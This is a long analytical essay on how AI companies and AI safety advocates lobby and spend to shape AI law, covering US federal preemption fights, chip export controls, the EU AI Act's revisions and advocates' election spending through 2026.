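House Republican leaders tried again to ban state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the annual defense authorization bill. Trump now openly supported overriding state laws, but several Republicans objected, including Greene, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Democrats were also opposed. A letter released by Rep. Matsui's office (2025) urged congressional leaders to keep any such ban out of the bill. The final version did not include one.

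The letter also objected to a draft executive order that had leaked a week earlier. Trump signed the order on December 11. It directed the Justice Department to form a team to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States on that list could lose some of their broadband money. The order also asked two independent agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, to consider rules or policies that might override state requirements.

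An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration has to persuade a court that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law, or pressure the state into not enforcing it. Colorado's law on AI discrimination became the test case, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt to override state AI laws since Trump's order and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order.

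The industry therefore got an executive order, which is weaker than a law and can be canceled by a later president. But even a threatened lawsuit can make legislators cautious about passing a new bill. The order also directed White House advisers to draft a federal law overriding state rules other than child-safety laws, an exception that shows some influence from the July coalition.

### Did donations buy the order?

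To get an executive order, a group has to persuade only the president and perhaps a few advisers, so donations and personal access may be more useful at the White House than in Congress.

Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were among the technology donors that each gave about $1 million to Trump's inauguration. In September 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. In July Trump had said nothing specific about a ban on state AI laws, but by November he was campaigning for one.

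The policy was already taking shape before the Brockmans' gift, although the sequence looks suspicious. Sacks, an investor who favored light regulation, had supported the ten-year ban in June. In his AI Action Plan in July, Trump had told agencies to consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome rules. He could also have concluded, after Congress failed to act, that an order was the only option left. The earlier inauguration gifts might have helped the industry get a hearing, but so might Trump's general dislike of regulation.

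Access did not always depend on money either. Davis texted Trump without funding from any AI company, and Trump stayed out of the July fight. A document or witness linking a gift to the decision would be good evidence that the gift mattered, but none has come to light.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which offered federal safeguards in return for limits on state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main terms, which the table compares with the two 2025 proposals.

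| | House ban, May 2025 | Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Five years | Three years |
| State laws affected | Nearly all laws aimed at AI | Most laws aimed at AI, with partial exemptions for children and artists | Laws on how companies develop AI models |
| How it would bind states | Directly | As a condition of new broadband grants | Directly |
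| New federal duties for AI developers | None | None | Public safety plans and audits |

The draft would still let states regulate how people use AI, for example in hiring or health care. It would override a California law that makes developers summarize their training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which meant moving their requirements into federal law. State attorneys general could still enforce those requirements, but state legislatures could not strengthen them for three years.

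The bill would require companies with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, defined as harms that kill or injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The plans would have to cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI would also face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

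On some points the draft was tougher than the state laws it would replace. It included audits, which legislators in California and New York had dropped during negotiations. The federal penalty could reach $1 million a day, while California's law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

Safety advocates opposed the draft anyway. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First's Democratic arm, told Roll Call that it turned a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling." His group had already bought ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose any ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." House Democrats, labor unions and consumer advocates also rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported,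 although three Democrats had helped release it.

Their objection makes more sense if Congress is unlikely to update the rules. A state can amend its AI law every year, as Connecticut has repeatedly done with its privacy law, while Congress has never passed a comprehensive privacy law. An audit requirement that looked strong in 2026 might be out of date by 2028, and states could not add to it. But the ban would end after three years, and no state had passed an audit requirement that companies would have to meet during that time. Advocates who reject the trade are betting that states will do better, or that Congress will offer better terms later.

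### After the midterms

Neither the two 2025 proposals nor the 2026 draft had become law by early December 2026. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

Democrats' victory in November improved the advocates' bargaining position. From January, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor, and Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has promised to fight for aggressive action on AI. But Senate Democrats will be four votes short of ending a filibuster, and Trump can veto what they pass. So they can't impose safeguards on their own, though companies will need their support to override state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal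 standard has become more feasible. If one passes, it will probably resemble the Obernolte–Trahan trade, with more protection for the public in return for any limits on states.

### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Chip exports divide AI companies differently. Nvidia makes money selling chips to China, while other American companies want the chips for themselves or want to keep them from Chinese competitors.

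The Biden administration had banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that a wider ban would backfire because Chinese developers would buy from Huawei, which would use the revenue to catch up, and programmers around the world might stop depending on Nvidia's software. Supporters of export controls reply that Chinese AI companies are short of good chips, so each one Nvidia sells them eases the shortage and may help China's military.

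The case for banning chip sales to China depends largely on how fast Huawei would improve with the Chinese market to itself. If Huawei would soon match Nvidia with or without a ban, a ban costs American companies sales for little benefit. If it can't make enough good chips for years, selling to China gives up a real advantage.

Trump tightened and then loosened restrictions on chip sales to China in 2025. In early April, Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where seats reportedly cost $1 million. Days later the administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China, which effectively stopped the sales. In July, shortly after Huang met Trump at the White House, the administration said it would grant the licenses. Nvidia and its competitor AMD then agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips. On December 8 Trump said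 that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25%.

Huang's July visit came before the policy changed, but the expensive dinner in April came just before a defeat, so timing alone is weak evidence of his influence. Trade talks are a strong alternative explanation for the July decision. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need, and Lutnick said publicly that the H20 licenses were part of a deal to get them back. The government's share of revenue may also have appealed to Trump. Huang probably helped persuade him, but these events don't show whether the argument would have worked without the other incentives.

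### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Warren sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included the measure in its version of the defense bill that October.

AI companies lobbied on both sides. Microsoft and Anthropic supported the act, and Amazon's cloud business reportedly told Senate staff that it did too. All three need large numbers of chips, and the act would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers. Nvidia opposed the act and said the company was not depriving any American customer of chips.

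The final defense bill left out both the act and the ban on state AI laws. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says Nvidia had lobbied to remove the act with White House backing. Trump supported the industry's position in both fights, but only Nvidia won. This fits the general advantage of blocking, since Nvidia needed to keep a measure out of the bill, while the companies that wanted to override state laws needed to get one in. But Nvidia also faced a narrower coalition, because few governors or parents' groups were campaigning on chip sales.

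Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. That figure is probably too high for this bill alone, because it is about what Nvidia reported for lobbying on all federal issues in 2025. Even $5 million would be small beside the sales at stake. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion, nearly 500 times as much, from less advanced chips sold in China in one recent quarter.

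### Export limits in the 2026 defense bill

Supporters of export controls tried again in 2026 with three bills. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Sen. Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill in July. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) described adding all three to the defense bill as a new escalation in the rivalry with China.

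The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also covers Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in foreign data centers, and it would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

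Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration that fall to remove or soften the limits, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, similarly argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the defense bill should not harm the American chip industry.

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. He first endorsed them on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Later that morning, his committee questioned Huang about chip smuggling, sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed and an undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate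 Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). In May 2025, Nvidia had dismissed Anthropic's account of chip smuggling as "tall tales." Huang now told senators he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, but said the company had followed the export rules.

The hearing also showed how close Huang was to the administration. While Huang was briefly absent as chief executive the month before, Trump phoned him twice and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Scott endorsed the export limits despite that access. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he didn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

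The scandal can't fully explain why these bills got further than the GAIN AI Act, because they were in the defense bill months before the scandal broke. It may have made it harder for Scott to hold out. The bills are also less strict than they might have been. The draft MATCH Act would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators changed this to a requirement for US permission. The AI OVERWATCH Act bans Blackwell chips, which Trump had already left out of his H200 decision, so it would mostly turn current policy into law.

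As of early December, Congress had not passed the defense bill. If the bill passes, the administration could still license H200 sales case by case, although Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under such licenses. Congress could use its 30 days to block a license, but, as with arms sales, it would presumably have to pass a resolution that the president could veto. Nvidia would therefore still mainly need to persuade the White House.

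## The European Union's AI Act

In 2024 the European Union adopted the first comprehensive AI law. Companies had been lobbying over it since before ChatGPT existed, with almost no election spending. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has no campaigns to fund because national governments nominate its members. Voters elect the European Parliament, mostly from party lists and under national rules on political money, and its members face nothing like an American super PAC. National governments also negotiate each law through the Council of the EU. Europe therefore offers a rough test of what companies can get from lobbying alone.

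### What EU records show

The EU Transparency Register lists organizations that lobby EU institutions and shows roughly how much each company and trade association spends a year. Since December 2024, more than 1,400 Commission officials have been allowed to meet only registered lobbyists and have had to publish minutes of those meetings (Kergueno, *Who really has the EU's ear*, 2026). US lobbying reports lack this detail. Members of the European Parliament must also publish their meetings, but they may meet unregistered lobbyists, and only slightly over half of members record organizations under their official names.

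The spending figures are less reliable than the meeting records. Companies declare their spending as a broad range, such as €100,000 to €199,999, and face no fines for errors. The European Biogas Association declared less than €100,000, although it also reported 12 full-time lobbyists and €156,000 in payments to outside firms, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). Some organizations declare too much. In 2025, a complaint from two watchdog groups led to €47.7 million in corrections, about 95% of it from lowered figures or deleted entries. Since 2021, nonprofits have declared their whole budget instead of a lobbying budget, so the register cannot be used to compare their lobbying spending with that of companies.

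The technology industry declared spending about €151 million a year on lobbying the EU in late 2025, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. LobbyControl gives €73 million for 2026, but it counts only the 23 companies and associations that declared at least €1 million each. Meta declared over €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Meta reports spending roughly as much in Washington in six months, though the EU defines lobbying more broadly.

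Companies had 40% of the meetings with commissioners' personal staff in 2025 and trade associations had 29%, while nonprofits had 16%, down from 22% in the Commission's previous term, according to The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026). For the 13 commissioners involved in simplifying EU rules, the split was 84% business and 7.8% civil society, according to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026). These shares measure access, and finding out what that access achieved requires comparing what companies asked for with what the law says.

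### OpenAI and the "high-risk" label

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose systems are hard to classify this way because the same model can screen applicants or write poems. In 2022 some lawmakers wanted to treat such systems as high-risk by default.

OpenAI argued against this at a meeting with Commission officials in June 2022 and in a seven-page paper that September. Perrigo (2023) published the paper in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. In it, OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for minor tasks in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description.

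The text Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and it left out the amendment. Lawmakers had also added an exemption for systems that only help people make decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that this "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI." The final law kept both features.

The final law closely matches what OpenAI asked for, but OpenAI's lobbying may not be the reason. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, and the Commission's original 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them later. Developers of all general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model is in that group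 if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's and New York's laws. OpenAI avoided the high-risk label but is still regulated, and it told Perrigo that it had supported the separate category.

### Mistral and three governments

The rules for these models, then called foundation models, nearly collapsed in the last weeks of negotiation. At a technical meeting on November 9, 2023, representatives of some governments opposed any such rules, and Parliament's side reportedly walked out two hours early. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the reversal by Germany, France and Italy to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which feared excessive regulation.

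The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct," according to Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023). Developers would publish technical information about their models, including the results of bias studies, but would face no penalties at first. The governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models.

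They lost on the main point, since the final law made the duties binding and allowed fines. Their position may still have helped secure the open-source exceptions, which suited Mistral, and the use of a code of practice to fill in the law's details. But that code sits under a binding law, which makes it very different from the one they had proposed.

Mistral's influence probably owed little to its lobbying budget. It was a young company, and France had its own reasons to want a domestic competitor to OpenAI. A government that wants a company to succeed may listen to it even if the company hasn't donated to anyone's campaign.

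### The code of practice

The code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the act. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets its legal duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, with input from about 1,000 participants.

In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft of the AI Code of Practice "regulatory overreach," according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code, Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

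Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the campaign groups behind much of this research, concluded in April 2025 that companies had weakened the code. But the experts didn't finish the code until July, so the groups' report can't show what companies gained in the final version. That version kept substantial duties. Its copyright chapter commits developers to respecting website owners' refusals when they collect training data, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS 2025). Its safety chapter calls for independent evaluation of the most powerful models, with exceptions. California's SB 53 does not require such evaluation.

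Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Code of Practice, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Meta refused, which suggests that it did not get what it wanted. The other companies' signatures show that they found the text acceptable, but not whether lobbying had made it more so.

### The digital omnibus

Companies had more success after the act became law. In July 2025 technology businesses and their customers asked the Commission to delay it, and the Commission refused, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. In late October the Commission still said it wasn't considering a pause, Kroet reported in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). In November it proposed a delay as part of the digital omnibus, a package of changes to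 several EU digital laws.

Parliament approved the AI part on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council agreed on June 29, and the changes took effect in late July, days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

The table compares companies' requests with the results. The information on the requests and the Commission's proposal comes from *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. CCIA, DigitalEurope and Dot Europe are trade associations whose members include large technology companies.

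| Request | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules until at least 12 months after technical standards or guidance appear (DigitalEurope, CCIA) | Delay of almost a year and a half | Delay to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products |
| Pause the whole act (Meta) | No | No |
| End public registration of systems that companies themselves judge not to be high-risk (Dot Europe) | Yes | Registration duty changed, not abolished |
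| Allow use of sensitive personal data to correct bias in all AI systems and general-purpose models (Google) | Yes | Yes, where strictly necessary |

The new law also weakens the duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. The law also narrows which safety-related systems count as high-risk and removes industrial machinery from the act's direct scope, though the Commission can add AI requirements under separate machinery rules.

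Google's request on bias is the closest match, because the law extends the permission to the same systems and models Google had named. But a company trying to remove bias from its models may well need such data, so officials could have agreed on the merits. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also set out to find matches between corporate requests and the proposal. A full test would count the requests the Commission rejected, such as Meta's.

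### Competitiveness and American pressure

Officials had a practical reason for the delay. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the standards companies were meant to follow to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. This explains the delay better than it explains permanent changes such as the weaker training duty.

Worries about Europe's economy explain more than technology companies' lobbying does. In a September 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, named the AI Act and data protection law among the obstacles to growth. EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" that November, and the Commission has since proposed ten packages of cuts to regulation on subjects from farming to defense, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Lobbying by technology companies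 can't account for a program that broad, though other industries were lobbying for it too.

Technology companies used the opportunity. Less than two weeks after Draghi's report, Meta organized an open letter that claimed to represent European businesses. LobbyControl found that at least a third of the signatories worked for Meta, received money from it or partnered closely with it. When the Commission held five workshops on how its digital rules worked in practice, 114 of the 138 participants were companies and nine were civil society groups. A Commission spokesperson rejected the claim that lobbying had shaped the proposal and called the process comprehensive and transparent, according to Inside Telecom's *EU Tech Rules Face US Pressure as Big Tech Lobbying Targets GDPR*.

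The US government also applied pressure. President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies, and Meta's Joel Kaplan said in February 2025 that the company would ask for Trump's help when it felt EU rules discriminated against it. In March 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, postponed a €1 billion fine on Google under a different law, reportedly to avoid American retaliation.

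American pressure probably made a delay to the AI Act more likely, but it doesn't explain well which rules were delayed. The omnibus largely left in place the rules for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which also cover European banks, employers and manufacturers. The machinery exemption also looks more like a concession to European industry than to Washington.

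### What civil society groups won and lost

More than 130 civil society groups and unions opposed reopening the EU's digital laws, according to Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*. They failed to stop the changes to the AI Act. People assessed by employers or lenders using high-risk AI systems must wait another 16 months for most of the act's protections.

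The groups did better on some details. The Commission had proposed deleting a registration requirement for systems that companies themselves declare exempt, but the adopted law keeps it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Lawmakers also cut a grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three.

The largest addition was a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It covers systems built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Campaigners wanted stronger protection, but the scandal probably did more than their lobbying to secure it, because few politicians would defend the practice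 once voters had heard of it.

### Influence without campaign money

In Brussels, as in California and New York, companies won later deadlines and softer wording but failed to prevent a law. Campaign money therefore can't be necessary for such gains, which is consistent with the little weight that Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave to donations.

The European record is weaker evidence about whether campaign money would have bought more. EU officials depend on outside expertise, and a government may protect a national company for its own reasons, so lobbying could work differently there than in Congress. The comparison is also harder to make after Trump's return to office in January 2025. If technology companies' donations in the United States helped win his support against EU rules, then American political money had some effect in Brussels too. The disputes of 2022 and 2023 are better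 evidence because they came before his return. In those disputes, the companies kept general-purpose models out of the high-risk category but could not keep binding rules for these models out of the law.

Companies are already asking for more changes. Meta said that the omnibus proposal "falls significantly short" and called for a pause on digital laws still being introduced, according to LobbyControl. The part of the package that would loosen data protection law was still pending in July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Because of the delay, most of the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027, which gives companies time to seek further changes to them.

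## What AI safety advocates have spent and won

Safety advocates spend far less on lobbying than AI companies do, but in the 2026 elections they outspent the largest industry network. They have been most successful at stopping federal proposals. They have also helped pass state laws, though weaker ones than they wanted.

### Who pays

The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building AI that people can't control, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. According to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), Encode's founder said in 2023 that its main funding came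 from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay.

Comparing a foundation's grants with a company's lobbying reports would greatly overstate how much AI safety advocates have to spend on lobbying in Washington. Much of Coefficient Giving's AI money pays for research, and charities may do only limited lobbying. Groups that want to lobby more set up a social welfare nonprofit, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund or Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

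Anthropic is the main corporate donor. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In July Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million, bringing its share of the total to at most about 40%. Neither gift may be used to influence any candidate's election. Anthropic said it wanted to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate," and called for laws that would let governments check companies' safety claims, fine violators and block dangerous models.

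### Lobbying against lobbying

ARI spent $2.81 million on federal lobbying between April 2024 and early 2026, according to Legis1. That total may double-count $980,000 in payments to three outside firms, because ARI's own reports should already include them. Without the double counting, the total would be $1.83 million.

The figures for the other groups are also uncertain. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* puts the group's 2025 lobbying spending at $420,000, including $110,000 for an outside firm, but the site's automated check could not confirm it. Legis1 found two reports of $110,000 each for the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is linked to Coefficient Giving, for the second quarter of 2026. Both reports involve the same lobbying firm, so they may describe the same money. The table gives a range in each case and repeats the companies' own totals for comparison.

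| Organization | Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | April 2024 to early 2026 | $1.83–2.81 million |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2025 | $310,000–420,000 |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | Second quarter of 2026 | $110,000–220,000 |
| OpenAI | 2024 and 2025 | $4.75 million |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $3.1 million |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2026 | $5.9 million |

Over roughly the same two years, ARI spent between two-fifths and three-fifths as much as OpenAI. In a single quarter, Meta spent more than twice ARI's total. Anthropic lobbies for some of the safeguards advocates want, but also over its own disputes with the government, so it doesn't clearly belong to either side.

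Advocates lobby much as companies do. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported spending $230,000 in the third quarter of 2024, about half of OpenAI's quarterly average that year. One of its two lobbyists had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and the other had worked in the White House budget office. Under two of its three issue codes, the group wrote only that it lobbied on the "responsible governance" of AI and other emerging technologies, which is hardly more informative than OpenAI's entries.

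Lobbying registers contain even less information about ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. It joined Germany's register in January 2026 and declared no lobbying spending there for 2025 (Bundestag lobby register, 2026). By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians in Britain, where it has been most active, had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. That is impressive for a small group, though signing a statement is easier for a politician than voting for a law.

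### Election money against election money

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections by mid-October. Leading the Future, an industry network, had spent $28.4 million by about the same date, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The advocates were no longer badly outspent, though the comparison somewhat overstates their position because the $48 million includes gifts from individual donors, while the $28.4 million leaves out other industry money, such as Meta's.

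Some of this money was a reaction to the industry's spending. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund, told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he didn't want AI companies to repeat what the crypto industry did in 2024. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, raised $11.7 million and spent part of it against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Leading the Future reported no new donations from July through September. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a House Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

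AI safety advocates spend partly to assure politicians of help if they are attacked for supporting regulation. Brad Carson of Public First Action told politicians that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards." In October his network gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills and was running for Congress. If fear of an attack deters politicians from regulating AI, a credible promise of help should reduce that fear even when the money doesn't change the result of a race.

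Tomorrow Together, a new super PAC that favors AI and data center regulation, won all six races it entered, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). Democrats had a strong night, which may explain that record. Election spending has also caused tension with the advocates' natural allies. When Guardrails Alliance opposed some Democrats, others in the party warned that this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

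### State bills

Advocates have brought similar bills to one state after another, copying a method that companies used to spread weak privacy laws. In early January 2026, Encode and the Secure AI Project, another nonprofit that supports safety bills, hired lobbyists from the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other. On January 15 a Republican legislator introduced a bill requiring AI chatbot companies to publish safety plans. By mid-March the two groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska, the Washington Examiner reported. They also supported similar Republican bills in Utah and Tennessee.

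The timing is good evidence that the groups worked with the sponsors, but it doesn't show who approached whom. The Secure AI Project says that many legislators come to it. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to Doug Fiefia's campaign days before he introduced his bill, which looks more suspicious. But Fiefia kept supporting the bill after the White House pressed him to drop it, and a $10,000 donation is unlikely to explain that. Encode may have given to a legislator who already agreed with it.

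This tactic has produced the advocates' clearest legislative gains. Encode co-sponsored SB 53 in California, New York adopted much of the same text, and Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law. But writing the first draft gave advocates less control than Amazon had over Virginia's privacy law, because the companies the AI bills affected were powerful enough to get major changes before the governors signed.

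### Fellows in government offices

Some organizations pay the salaries of experts who work in government for a year or two. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A fellow gives a congressional office with few staff free help from someone who understands the subject, which is a very direct form of the subsidy Hall and Deardorff describe.

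The influence of funded fellowships is also hard for outsiders to see, because a fellow is not a lobbyist and the funder's spending doesn't appear on a lobbying report. A fellow who helps write a bill may sincerely believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the funder may have supported the program because it attracts people with that view. The money can then affect the bill without anyone instructing the fellow. Critics can reasonably ask why a company lobbyist must register when this help doesn't have to be reported in the same way.

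Horizon replies that it publishes its fellows' names and host offices, and that its funders do not choose or place fellows. The offices can also ignore a fellow's advice. Politico later reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia were also supporting AI fellows in Congress, in a separate program run by a scientific society. That weakens the charge that safety groups have a special advantage, but not the complaint about hidden influence, which applies to the companies too.

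No study has measured how much fellows change policy. Researchers could compare the number of AI bills and amendments from offices that got a fellow with the number from offices that wanted one but didn't get one. The comparison would still be imperfect if fellows prefer offices that already care about AI.

### Letters, testimony and polls

Letters from experts have attracted more attention than action. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI developers to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading company did pause. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, which made the subject easier for politicians to discuss, but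 it included no proposal for a particular law.

Letters probably matter more when the signers are people legislators have to work with. ARI helped organize a letter against a federal ban on state AI rules, signed by 260 state lawmakers split almost evenly between the parties, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*. Those lawmakers were defending their own powers, and senators could expect to meet some of them in their home states. This fits the experiments in which messages from constituents moved legislators more than a lobbyist's facts did.

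Parents' public testimony has been effective, but its influence is hard to separate from other pressure. In September 2025, a Senate subcommittee heard from parents whose teenagers had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. The next month, senators introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors, and California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots. California's legislature had passed that law before the hearing, so the hearing could not have influenced its vote, although one of the parents, Megan Garcia, had also campaigned for the law.

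Whistleblowers have had a narrower effect. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked for the right to warn the public about risks. A federal whistleblower bill followed in 2025, but Legis1 still listed it among the disputed AI bills in 2026. The California and New York laws dropped most or all of the whistleblower protection that their early drafts contained.

Encode also paid for polls, including one in Utah that found broad support for Fiefia's bill. It then cited the result in mass text messages urging voters to contact their representatives. An advocate's poll is weak evidence of what voters care about, since most people will agree that a powerful technology should be safe. The texts may have had more effect than the poll, if enough voters acted on them.

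### Allies with other reasons

Advocates have gained most from working with people whose main concern isn't catastrophic risk. Child-safety groups, musicians and conservative activists were all important in the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban on state AI laws. Encode tries to keep such alliances possible by promoting politicians as different as the Democrat Pete Buttigieg and Senator Marsha Blackburn. In April 2026, advocacy groups urged Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support, Axios reported. The groups pointed to rising costs, harm to children, lost jobs and deepfakes, which worry more voters than losing control of an AI system does.

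Companies can try to split these alliances by satisfying one partner at a time. In a December 2025 order, Trump asked for a federal law that would override state AI rules except those on child safety. If child-safety groups accept such an offer, AI safety advocates lose the allies who made their case easiest to explain.

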